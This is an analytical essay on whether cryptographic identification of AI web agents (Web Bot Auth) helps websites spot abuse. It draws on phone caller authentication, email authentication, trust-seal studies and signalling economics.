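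A verified account cost almost ten times as much as the stolen details alone, which suggests that AI had not made strict checks worthless by early 2026. If any criminal with a stolen identity could use AI to pass a live check cheaply, competition among sellers would have brought the two prices close together. A single set of prices can't show whether the gap is shrinking, so researchers would need to track it over time, as the Cambridge index does for phone verifications.

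Agents may also make each identity last longer. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that agents can vary their methods, adjust when they meet a security measure and behave much like an ordinary logged-in user. If this lets the spammer make 1,000 attempts before a service notices, instead of 100, the cost per attempt of a $0.50 identity falls from $0.005 to $0.0005. To restore the original cost, the service would have to detect abuse ten times as quickly or accept only identities that cost $5, which honest newcomers would also have to pay.

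## Whether a missing identity is a useful warning sign

If enough honest agents have an identity, an attacker who refuses to get one may still become easier to catch, because a service can treat a missing identity as a reason to look more closely. How useful this warning sign is depends mainly on how many honest agents still lack an identity.

### A million sessions

In a hypothetical million agent sessions, 20,000 are malicious, and none of those carries an identity. If 2.3% of the 980,000 benign sessions carry one, 957,460 don't, and 2.0% of all unidentified sessions are malicious. A service would find malicious sessions at almost the same rate by picking from all sessions at random. If 90% of benign sessions carry an identity, only 98,000 don't, and 16.9% of unidentified sessions are malicious.

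Few services would act on a missing identity alone, so the last column of the table combines it with a detector that flags 80% of malicious sessions and 2% of benign ones. If nobody had an identity, 45% of the sessions the detector flagged would be malicious.

| Benign sessions with an identity | Benign sessions without one | Malicious share of unidentified sessions | Malicious share of those the detector also flags |
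|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 957,460 | 2.0% | 46% |
| 50% | 490,000 | 3.9% | 62% |
| 90% | 98,000 | 16.9% | 89% |
| 99% | 9,800 | 67.1% | 99% |

Most of the improvement in the third column comes when nearly all benign sessions carry an identity. An unidentified session is more likely to be malicious than benign only once about 98% of benign sessions carry one. At 90%, a service that blocked every unidentified session would block about five benign sessions for each malicious one.

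The effect is easier to compare across cases as a change in odds, the ratio of malicious sessions to benign ones. If a share *q* of benign sessions carry an identity and no malicious ones do, a missing identity multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *q*). That factor is 1.02 when *q* is 2.3%, and 10 when *q* is 90%.

### How few honest agents identify themselves

Arkose Labs, which sells fraud and bot prevention to companies such as Meta, Roblox and Expedia, published the 2.3% figure in its first *State of Agentic AI Trust Report*, which covers real traffic from July to September 2026. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 2.3% of the agent sessions Arkose judged legitimate carried a verified Web Bot Auth signature. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the other 97.7% included no verified disclosure of identity. The ChatGPT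 agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only agent to sign at scale.

Arkose has a commercial interest in showing that websites can't rely on signatures, and it judged for itself what counts as "legitimate". Its data also cover only its own customers, at steps such as logins, registrations and checkouts. But the low figure is plausible, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found only one agent in 30 that signed its requests.

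Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate. If about 2% of those sessions and none of the other 22.6% carried a signature, learning that a session was unsigned would raise the chance that it wasn't legitimate from 22.6% to 23.0%. If 90% of legitimate sessions carried a signature, that chance would rise to about 74%.

The 22.6% depends on what Arkose counts as an agent. Hinton explains that the company counts only named agent products and classifies all other automation, including homemade attack agents, as bots. Counting the homemade ones as agents would raise the malicious share, but a missing signature would still multiply the odds that an agent is malicious by only about 1.02.

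Arkose's figures end just before some of Muse's requests began to carry signatures. If Meta signed all of Muse's traffic and this brought the identified share of benign sessions to 62%, then 5.1% of the unidentified sessions in the million-session example would be malicious. Meta's decision alone would have more than doubled the value of a missing identity as a warning, though about 95% of unidentified sessions would still be benign.

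The example may also assume too accurate a detector. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from Instinct, another personal agent, as medium or high risk, because Instinct rotates its device fingerprints across home and mobile networks as attackers do. It gave 24.9% of Muse's sessions the same rating, but linked no session from either agent to an attack. Detectors can therefore mistake benign agents that hide from websites for attackers, and these agents will be the last to identify themselves. At 90% adoption, if the detector flagged 10% of the remaining benign sessions instead of 2%, the malicious share of flagged, unidentified sessions would be 62% instead of 89%.

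### Telling agents from people

These calculations cover only sessions that a service already knows to be automated. But most visitors are people, whose browsers don't sign anything. Hinton reports that roughly one in 5,200 of the sessions Arkose examined came from a named agent. If all those agents signed every request, the number of unsigned sessions would fall by only about 0.02%. A site that can't detect agents some other way would learn almost nothing from a missing signature, even if every honest agent signed.

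Agents that don't identify themselves can be hard to detect. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes traffic that the security vendor Cequence observed at a large telecom carrier in September, starting the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent. The traffic signed in, completed security checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping baskets, all while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It stood out when a new browser version was released, because about 98% of it switched within 48 hours, while the carrier's customers took about two weeks to update. This suggested that one operator was updating all the browsers together.

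That clue identifies only a large group of sessions. To judge individual sessions, researchers at the internet company Akamai look at how the mouse moves. Agents tend to go straight to what they want and often pause for two or three seconds between actions. But people who open a page, click one link and leave look much the same, and Akamai's model sometimes mistakes them for agents. If a shop then also counted the missing signature against such a customer, it would be counting the same mistake twice.

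Attackers can also avoid looking automated. Cequence reports that behavioural analysis at one consumer brand blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Those attackers were already passing as people, so having more honest agents sign their requests would not have made the attackers easier to spot.

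### Agents that claim a name

A missing signature is much more informative when a visitor claims to be an agent that normally signs. According to Pogorelec, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October 2026 that used the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page, where attackers tried stolen usernames and passwords, and every one failed. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another attacker who posed as 32 AI bots while searching for login details.

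Suppose an agent signs its visits 78.4% of the time, as ChatGPT's does, and impostors make an equal number of visits under its name, all unsigned. For every 100 visits by impostors, there would be 21.6 unsigned genuine visits, so impostors would account for 82% of unsigned visits under that name. If the agent always signed, every unsigned visit under its name would come from an impostor.

A provider can make a missing signature a useful warning sign even if no other company signs its requests. If the provider signs every request its agents send and tells websites so, they have reason to suspect any unsigned request that uses its name. Google can't yet offer that assurance for Google-Agent because it signs only some of the agent's requests.

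The attackers Cequence described could have avoided a signature check by dropping the agent's name and presenting themselves as Chrome, as Muse does. The marketplace would then have had no claimed agent identity to check. The attackers would have lost any favourable treatment the name brought them, which matters if the marketplace lets known agents in more easily than unknown visitors. Pogorelec reports that Cequence advises ignoring the name and watching the session, because a visitor that only tries to sign in and always fails is abusive whatever name it uses. This would have worked here without signatures, but a signature check could have rejected the first request, before a pattern of failed sign-ins had formed.

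### Caller authentication in the United States

The closest full-scale test comes from US telephone networks. Scammers often fake the number on a victim's screen (spoofing), and phone companies now use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate callers' numbers. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, explains how the system works. The company that puts a call onto the network signs a short record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C (the attestation). The record travels with the call, and the company at the other end checks it with a public key.

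The attestation shows how much the signing company knows about its customer, not whether the recipient wants the call. TransNexus, which sells software for authenticating calls and blocking robocalls (automated calls, some of them legal), publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies. The table uses its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), except for the last row, which is an estimate based on the other rows.

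| Attestation | What the signing company vouches for | Share of calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Only where the call entered its network, for example from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| None of these | – | 52.5% | About 3.5% |

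The overall robocall rate was 3.2%. Of every 100 calls, those with an attestation of A, B or C included about 1.4 robocalls (0.338 × 1.6 + 0.057 × 3.8 + 0.080 × 7.8). The other 1.8 or so robocalls were among the 52.5 calls with none of these attestations, which gives the estimated rate of 3.5% for those calls.

This is only approximately the rate for unsigned calls. TransNexus reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, but the shares for A, B and C add up to 47.5%, so the last row includes some signed calls. If those signed calls contained no robocalls, the rate for unsigned calls alone was about 4.0%. If they contained robocalls at the same rate as C-level calls, it was about 2.8%. The estimate also assumes that the overall rate covers unsigned calls. If it covers only signed ones, the figures don't measure robocalls among unsigned calls.

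On the natural reading of the figures, a missing signature was almost useless as a warning, raising the chance that a call was a robocall from 3.2% to perhaps 3.5%. If no robocaller had signed, 7.1% of unsigned calls would have been robocalls, because all the robocalls would have been among the 45.2% of calls that arrived unsigned. But about 43% of robocalls had an attestation, only slightly less than the 47.5% of all calls that had one.

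The attestation level was more informative. An A roughly halved the chance that a call was a robocall, while a C more than doubled it. A phone company that treated unsigned calls as the most suspicious would have been wrong, because signed calls at level C were about twice as likely as unsigned calls to be robocalls.

Even an A grade means little when the provider signing the call has a high robocall rate. Each month TransNexus identifies the ten providers whose signed calls have the highest robocall rates. In July, that month's ten gave an A to 98.6% of their calls, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). In August, the top ten gave an A to 71% and a C to 27%. Some of the change may reflect different companies entering the top ten. These providers have an obvious motive to choose the grade that other companies trust most.

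Investigators also find that many suspected illegal calls are signed. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises the work of the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspected illegal calls to their source. In 65% of its tracebacks, the originating company had signed the call. About 75 tracebacks involved a spoofed number with an A, and in about 45 cases spoofed calls with an A came from a hacked calling platform. Because the group doesn't choose calls at random, the 65% figure can't show whether illegal calls are signed more often than others. It is still enough to rule out the assumption in the million-session example that bad actors never identify themselves.

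### Why honest calls arrive unsigned

Many honest calls also have no signature. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, and older equipment strips the signature from calls that pass through it. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for phone companies, reports that about 85% of traffic between the seven largest US carriers is signed, compared with around 20% among the others. The gap isn't closing quickly. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) gives 17.5% for traffic between smaller carriers in 2025.

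A dentist in a small town may therefore place an unsigned call because the local phone company hasn't replaced its switches. If robocallers never signed and honest callers signed at these rates, a missing signature would multiply the odds of a robocall by about 6.7 between two large carriers, but by only 1.25 between small ones. A phone company that knows a call's route can thus learn more from a missing signature than the national average suggests.

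Bad actors also hide among the unsigned calls. Telecompetitor (2025) reports that robocallers used older circuits to remove signatures and obscure where their traffic came from. In its *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, TransNexus told the FCC that routing calls this way lets some signing companies "launder" their identity. Robocallers can also get a good grade from a careless provider, and TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls carried an A.

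The share of signed calls in TransNexus's data rose from 38.0% in September 2025, which *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (TransNexus, 2025) called the lowest in 18 months, to 54.8% the following August. That is still far from 90%, even though US law has pushed phone companies to sign calls and they have been deploying the technology for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026). No such law pushes agents to use Web Bot Auth, but signed web requests don't have to cross telephone exchanges from the 1980s, so honest agents could reach high coverage much faster if a few large providers signed their requests.

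### What the FCC concluded

The FCC has not blamed the technology for these results. Its first report to Congress found that STIR/SHAKEN authenticated caller ID effectively but that some providers might be applying it inconsistently or incorrectly, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. The May 2026 notice cites the second such report, from 2025, for three benefits that don't depend on a missing signature being suspicious: signatures deter spoofing, help investigators trace calls, and provide data to the software that decides which calls to block or label.

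According to the notice, measures against illegal calls are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them", and many bad providers remain. It cites an analysis by ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, in which 45 carriers accounted for 90% of problematic calls. By comparison, the FCC's database of providers had 10,872 entries in April 2026. The calls ZipDX analysed may not be representative, but if the pattern is even roughly right, knowing which company signed a call is far more useful than knowing whether anyone signed it.

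In its comments for the second review, ZipDX therefore recommended that phone companies judge calls by the signer's reputation. For agents, this would mean recording how traffic from each signing key behaves. If a shop found that most card testing came through a few signed services, it could act against those services and leave unsigned visitors alone. This benefit comes from the identities that are present and starts with the first signed request. It is a better-supported argument for identifying only some agents than the claim that everyone else will stand out.

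The FCC also proposes that phone companies refuse unsigned calls that arrive over internet-based networks, where signing is technically possible. Companies would have to collect information about the providers that send them traffic, including whether those providers rely on older equipment. They would then know which providers had a technical reason for sending unsigned calls. The proposal would block callers who merely neglected to sign, but a robocaller with a careless provider could still get an A grade for its calls. The FCC therefore pairs the proposal with stricter rules on who may receive each grade.

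### Bulk email

Email went through a similar change with stricter gatekeepers. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Gmail defined bulk senders as those sending around 5,000 or more messages a day. Senders had to list the servers allowed to send for their domain, add a cryptographic signature to each message, and publish a policy, known as DMARC, on how to treat messages that use the domain's name but fail these checks. They also had to keep their rate of spam complaints low.

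Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. Newsletters that corrected their settings contributed to this fall, as did spammers who gave up, so it doesn't measure how much spam fell. But it does show that a few dominant email providers can get honest senders to authenticate quickly when their mail won't be delivered otherwise. Phone companies, by contrast, have been reluctant to refuse unsigned calls while so many honest calls are unsigned.

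Spammers could adapt by authenticating their messages. Anyone can register a domain for a few dollars, set up the required records and send spam that passes every authentication check. Some spammers send mail in the name of a respected company instead. In 2024, the security company Guardio Labs described a campaign that exploited permissive settings at Proofpoint, an email security company, to send millions of messages a day in the name of firms such as Disney. The messages passed authentication because they went out through servers that the firms had authorised.

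Email providers therefore still filter authenticated mail by its content and its sender's history. Authentication makes that history more reliable, because a spammer can't easily damage or exploit another domain's reputation unless someone makes a mistake like Proofpoint's. A missing signature is most useful against impersonation. If a bank signs all its mail and uses a DMARC policy to tell recipients to reject anything else, an unsigned message in the bank's name is almost certainly fake. Companies that run agents could adopt the same kind of policy for their own names.

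### When absence is informative

The telephone figures show why the simple formula needs a second term. Let *r* be the share of malicious sessions that carry an identity. A missing identity then multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by:

**(1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*)**

For US phone calls in August 2026, counting A, B and C as identified, *r* was about 43% and *q* about 48%, so the factor was only 1.09. The next table shows the malicious share of unidentified sessions in the earlier example of a million agent sessions, 2% of them malicious.

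| Benign sessions identified (*q*) | No attackers identified (*r* = 0) | Half of attackers identified | 90% of attackers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 16.9% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 67.1% | 50.5% | 16.9% |

A missing identity is a warning sign only when honest agents are more likely than attackers to carry one. If both are equally likely to carry one, its absence is uninformative, and if attackers are more likely to, its absence is mildly reassuring. High adoption among honest agents can't make up for issuers who carelessly give identities to attackers. If *q*, the share of honest agents with an identity, rises from 50% to 90% while *r*, the share of attackers with one, rises from zero to about 80%, a missing identity is no stronger a warning than before.

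The service must also be able to tell whether a visitor without an identity is an agent or a person. It can do this on an interface built only for agents, where every visitor is automated and an honest operator can reasonably be expected to sign. It can't assume the same on an ordinary web page, because people visit it too. Honest agents must also have had a fair chance to identify themselves.

How much a missing identity matters as a warning sign depends on how common abuse already is at the step the agent is taking. Pogorelec reports that 85% of agent visits in one Cequence sample were only reading pages or comparing products, while about one in seven went on to actions such as buying, signing in or managing an account. Hinton reports that 17.7% of all checkouts in Arkose's data were card testing or payment fraud. That figure includes people and ordinary bots, but if the same rate applied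 to agents, identifying 90% of honest agents and no attackers would mean that 68% of unidentified agents at the checkout were fraudulent. If 2.3% of honest agents were identified instead, the share would be 18%.

A retailer could therefore ignore a missing identity while an agent browses, then ask for an extra confirmation if that agent tries to pay. At the higher level of adoption, about two thirds of those confirmations would go to fraudsters. At today's level more than four fifths would go to honest customers, and the retailer would do about as well by asking every agent.

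These shares would all change once services began to act on them. If 90% of honest agents signed and retailers started challenging unsigned agents, attackers would have a reason to buy identities. If half of them did, the malicious share of the unidentified pool would fall from 16.9% to 9.3%, and 10,000 of the 20,000 malicious sessions would arrive with valid signatures.

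## Whether the wrong operators choose to comply

Once a valid signature gets an agent easier treatment, attackers have a reason to obtain one. Honest operators can obtain one too, but many have less to gain. If enough of them stay out while attackers join, attackers will make up a larger share of the identified tier than of the pool outside it. Economists call this adverse selection, in which those who choose to join a scheme are worse on the hidden quality that matters than those who don't.

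### From used cars to agents

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the problem using the example of used cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is any good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

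In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and owners sell if the price is at least their car's quality. At a price of *p*, the cars on sale have an average quality of *p*/2. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so the average car is worth only three quarters of *p* to them and they won't pay *p*. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars then withdraw them. Nobody trades, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

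With agents, too, the burden of complying can drive out honest members, while the value of the mark attracts dishonest ones. Suppose that joining a scheme takes 5 units a year of money and effort. A hobbyist who would gain 2 units from easier access to websites for a home-made agent stays out, but a fraudster joins because shops examine signed agents less closely, which would bring him a gain of 50.

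The table adds 200 small companies to this example. Each of the 1,000 hobbyists would gain 2, each company would gain 8, and each of the 50 fraudsters would gain 50.

| Cost of complying | Who joins | Members | Fraudulent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | 1,250 | 4% |
| 5 | Companies and fraudsters | 250 | 20% |
| 10 | Fraudsters only | 50 | 100% |

The scheme can also unravel as Akerlof's used-car market does. If compliance costs 5 and services notice that a fifth of the members are fraudulent, they may halve the advantages they give signed agents. The companies would then gain 4, which is less than compliance costs, and leave. The fraudsters would still gain 25 and stay.

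Real identification schemes are unlikely to lose all their honest members, because a large AI company gains far more from its agents' access than it spends on signing their requests. The cost of complying also keeps out spammers who earn almost nothing per identity. The remaining members will tend to be operators with a lot to gain, including large companies and serious fraudsters.

### When a mark is informative

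Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, gives the condition for a mark to be a good sign: trustworthy parties must hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Let *t* mean that a party is trustworthy and *s* that it holds the mark. By Bayes' rule:

**P(*t* given *s*) = P(*s* given *t*) × P(*t*) / P(*s*)**

Seeing the mark should raise someone's confidence only if the left-hand side is greater than P(*t*), their confidence beforehand. This requires P(*s* given *t*) to be greater than P(*s*), the share of all parties with the mark. Because P(*s*) is an average across trustworthy and untrustworthy parties, trustworthy parties must have the mark at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones.

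If a share *q* of benign agents and a share *r* of malicious agents carry an identity, seeing one multiplies the odds that an agent is malicious by *r*/*q*. When compliance costs 5 in the example above, *r* is 100% and *q* is about 17%, so an agent with an identity has six times the average odds of being malicious. An identity is reassuring, and a missing one is a warning sign, only if *q* exceeds *r*.

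Arkose found signatures on 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions. If more than 2.3% of abusive sessions carried one, a signature would be a reason for suspicion. Researchers would need to measure that share. They can't assume it is zero, since some robocallers get the highest grade of caller authentication.

### Edelman's study of website seals

Edelman tested the condition on more than 500,000 of the most visited websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, sold a privacy seal that Microsoft and eBay displayed. BBBOnline, a smaller rival, belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about companies.

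Edelman judged the sites using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor. Its software entered a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy certified sites | Untrustworthy share of the other sites |
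|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

0.38% of untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. Complex sites can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple ones, so he also compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. Among these, sites with a TRUSTe seal were still less likely to be trustworthy.

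BBBOnline did better than TRUSTe, and industry sources credited its detailed evaluation of applicants. Each applicant had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. The evidence that BBBOnline's seal was a positive sign is weak, though. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the average rate, and a result that low would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence that it avoided TRUSTe's problem is much stronger, because at TRUSTe's rate 15 or 16 of its sites would have been untrustworthy.

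The price of the seals can't explain the difference, since TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnline up to $7,000. But BBBOnline's careful checks were slow. It had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman published an early version of these findings in 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) rejected them. It said that it turned down 12% of applicants on average and required every site to make changes before certifying it. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. According to TRUSTe, of four certified sites that Edelman had criticised by name, two had left the programme, one had appeared on the public member list by mistake, and one would have to submit its software to a new review.

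Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its certification for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad throughout. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. This was a conflict of interest because SiteAdvisor offered its own website ratings.

Given the mistaken listing, some of the 50 untrustworthy sites may never have had a seal. Edelman names the mistakenly listed site and six near-identical ones on the list. If all seven were among the 50 and none was certified, 43 of 917 certified sites (4.7%) were untrustworthy, still almost twice the rate for other sites.

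TRUSTe was right that its seal had a narrower scope than SiteAdvisor's tests. The seal certified that sites disclosed how they used personal data and offered users a choice, so a site could qualify even if it sent its members hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate is weaker evidence in its defense, because the 88% of applicants it accepted could still be worse than average if the seal mostly attracted bad ones.

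### Why weak seals survive

Edelman offers two reasons why a worthless seal may persist, even though users should eventually ignore it and sites should stop paying for it. Some users are naive and never learn that it is worthless. Others learn slowly and judge the seal by the sites that held it in the past, so a certifier's good early members make the seal valuable to bad sites that join later.

Slow learning implies that a seal's membership should become less trustworthy over time, and TRUSTe's did. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman had no record of the sites' earlier behavior, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

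The certifier also has a financial incentive to keep standards low, because it earns a fee for each site it approves and nothing for one it rejects. TRUSTe reported revoking only two certifications in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

Web Bot Auth may be at the stage TRUSTe had reached in 1998. Its best-known signers are large companies such as OpenAI and Amazon, so a clean record now would be weak evidence about the operators who join once signatures are valuable. Websites could learn faster than TRUSTe's users did, because a shop can record which signed agents later prove fraudulent. But a shop that admits every signed agent under one rule and never checks the results is in the same position as Edelman's naive users.

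### Making compliance cost abusers more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly signal can separate good from bad. In its model, an employer can't tell which applicants are worth a wage of 1 and which are worth 2, but can see how much education each has. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

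Education therefore brings an extra wage of 1. The less productive applicants skip it if *y*\* is more than 1, and the more productive ones get it if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, even if education teaches them nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

Agents are a harder case, because a fraudster may gain much more from the mark than an honest operator does. To attract honest operators and keep out fraudsters, a scheme has to satisfy:

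**Fraudster's cost / honest operator's cost > fraudster's gain / honest operator's gain**

If the fraudster gains 50 from complying and the hobbyist gains 2, compliance has to cost the fraudster more than 25 times what it costs the hobbyist to deter the fraudster but not the hobbyist. A flat fee costs both the same, which is a ratio of 1, but a scheme can raise that ratio in several ways.

Revocation makes abusers pay repeatedly for new identities. Suppose an identity costs 1 unit and lasts a year, and a fraudster earns 50 units a year from fraud. A hobbyist who keeps the same identity pays 1 unit a year. A fraudster who loses an identity every week pays 52, which is more than the fraud earns. If the issuer takes a month to revoke each identity, the fraudster pays only 12 and can continue at a profit.

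Revocation depends on reports of bad behaviour. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, so buyers could complain without fear of retaliation. Marketplace quality improved, and Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan's *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* attributes 49% to 77% of the improvement to reduced adverse selection. Low-quality sellers mostly stayed on eBay but sold much less.

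Checking operators before issuing them an ID raises a fraudster's cost to the price of getting past the checks, which was $200 to $400 for a verified cryptocurrency account. A registered company that already has its documents can pass easily, but a hobbyist without a company may find it impossible.

A scheme could also require a deposit and keep it if the agent causes harm. Suppose the deposit is 100 and tying it up costs 5 a year. The expected cost is 65 for a fraudster with a 60% chance of losing the deposit, and 6 for an honest company with a 1% chance of losing it by mistake. The company that gains 8 from the mark joins, and the fraudster doesn't. The hobbyist who gains 2 still stays out, because the deposit costs more than that.

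The certifier could be held liable instead. Edelman suggests that a certifier that doesn't take reasonable care might have to pay for its worst mistakes, which would give it a reason to reject applicants. He also suggests publishing the complaints it receives. There is some evidence from sellers that protecting customers helps. *Reputation and Regulations* finds that eBay's buyer protection programme raised sellers' quality and led more low-quality sellers to leave.

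All of these measures can miss a fraudster who legitimately uses somebody else's identity. Cloudflare classifies an agent service with many users as an "intermediary", and its *Verified bots* warns that a website may trust the service without trusting every person using it. A fraudster can carry such a service's mark for the price of an account.

### Stricter badges on eBay

Stricter certification can change who holds a mark. In September 2009 eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to get, because sellers now needed very few low ratings and disputes as well as enough sales. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) found that the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%.

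eBay applied the same new rules to all of its roughly 400 product categories, but some categories lost many more badges than others. Hui and colleagues compared how these categories changed. They measured a seller's quality by the share of all transactions that received positive feedback, because almost every seller had a near-perfect public rating. New sellers were better on average in the categories that lost more badges, and the difference lasted for at least a year. The only existing sellers who clearly improved were those who lost their badge and won it back within three months.

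AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published study, quotes Hui as saying that a stricter badge also attracts more very low-quality sellers. When decent sellers lose their badges, buyers think less badly of sellers without one, and the worst sellers benefit. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because in the 2019 version the estimates for individual quality groups were statistically clear only for the top fifth of new sellers.

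Agent schemes would face the same trade-off. Suppose stricter checks cut the share of attackers with an identity from 50% to 5%, but also cut the share of honest agents with one from 90% to 60%. The odds that an identified agent is malicious would fall from 0.56 to 0.08 times the average odds. But a missing identity would be a weaker warning, multiplying the odds by about 2.4 instead of 5.

eBay also had an advantage that most issuers of agent identities lack. It ran the marketplace and could see every dispute, whereas an issuer may never learn that a purchase by one of its agents was fraudulent unless the shop reports it.

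### Who bears the cost now

Signing requests is easy, but getting websites to treat the signature as a reason to trust the operator is harder, because somebody has to vouch for the operator. To get onto Cloudflare's list, an operator has to apply, identify its agent honestly and behave acceptably, for instance by keeping its request rate reasonable.

An older policy, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, also required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that the bot would appear in the company's sampled data. An honest hobbyist's agent that compares broadband prices once a month could never meet that requirement, while a bot that copies price lists could meet it in minutes. This reverses Spence's condition, because the requirement is harder for the honest small operator to meet than for the operator of the copying bot.

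Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects to volume thresholds for this reason and adds that Cloudflare removes agents from its list when their traffic drops off. It accepts that curation keeps the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but argues that new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage when one company decides which agents count as good.

Being left out of a scheme that identifies compliant agents probably hurts newcomers most. Elfenbein reports in *Market structure reputation and value quality certification* that on eBay's UK site, a badge helped sellers most when they had a short record and few competitors had a badge. An established shopping agent may be able to rely on its reputation, but a start-up has little besides a badge to show customers.

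Complying is also harder for open-source projects. A company that hosts its agent can sign every customer's requests with its private key, but an open-source project can't include one in its published software because anyone could copy it. Each user has to set up a key and find someone to vouch for it, or send requests through a company that will sign them.

Akerlof warned that institutions that solve the problem of hidden quality can become concentrations of power. EFF, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection to Web Bot Auth in an article that Techdirt republished as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*. EFF argues that websites could use the signatures to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid, and so shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups. Some readers replied that AI companies' bots already impose heavy costs on small websites, which need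 a way to control them.

Letting websites choose among several lists of agents would spread the gatekeeping across more organisations. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes a common format in which different organisations can publish such lists, so a small website need not depend on one vendor. Competition could improve the lists if websites drop those that admit too many abusers, but it would make them worse if websites accepted every list and operators could choose the most lenient.

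Identification can also help small operators. Nottingham points out that a bot running on rented servers loses its reputation whenever its network address changes. A key lets the bot keep its reputation when it moves to a new address, which previously was possible mostly for operators with their own addresses.

### Limiting bots without naming them

For some honest operators, the main drawback of complying is being recognised. Rescorla and Barnes cite bots that track law enforcement activity on government sites, look for discrimination on housing or job sites, or compare shop prices. If these bots identify themselves, the websites they monitor can block them. A fraudster using a stolen name loses no privacy of their own, so a requirement to give a name can burden honest operators more than dishonest ones.

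Under a proposal called Anonymous Bot Authentication, a bot carries an endorsement that doesn't reveal its operator to the website. The website learns which issuer, or "anchor", gave the endorsement, and sets the same usage limit for every customer of that anchor. The bot can also hide its anchor among several that apply equivalent checks.

Charging for endorsements and limiting the requests each one allows can make high-volume abuse expensive, even when operators don't give websites their names. Suppose an anchor charges $100 for an endorsement and each website allows 1,000 requests a day per endorsement. An archivist who saves 800 pages a day from each of 500 websites needs one endorsement. Someone who wants to copy 100,000 pages a day from a single shop needs 100 endorsements, which cost $10,000, and has to pass the anchor's checks 100 times.

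The design does much less to stop a fraudster who needs only one successful purchase. It also weakens revocation, because a website that can't tell which customer misbehaved can only stop accepting the anchor, which shuts out all the anchor's honest customers too. Much therefore depends on how well the anchor checks customers before endorsing them. Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge that two operators who use different websites could pool their endorsements to exceed the limits.

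The anonymity is also incomplete. A website may still recognise a bot by its network address or technical traces, and a website that acts as its own anchor could give each customer a different key to tell them apart. Rescorla and Barnes published the draft for discussion in July 2026 and say it has not yet had significant security analysis.

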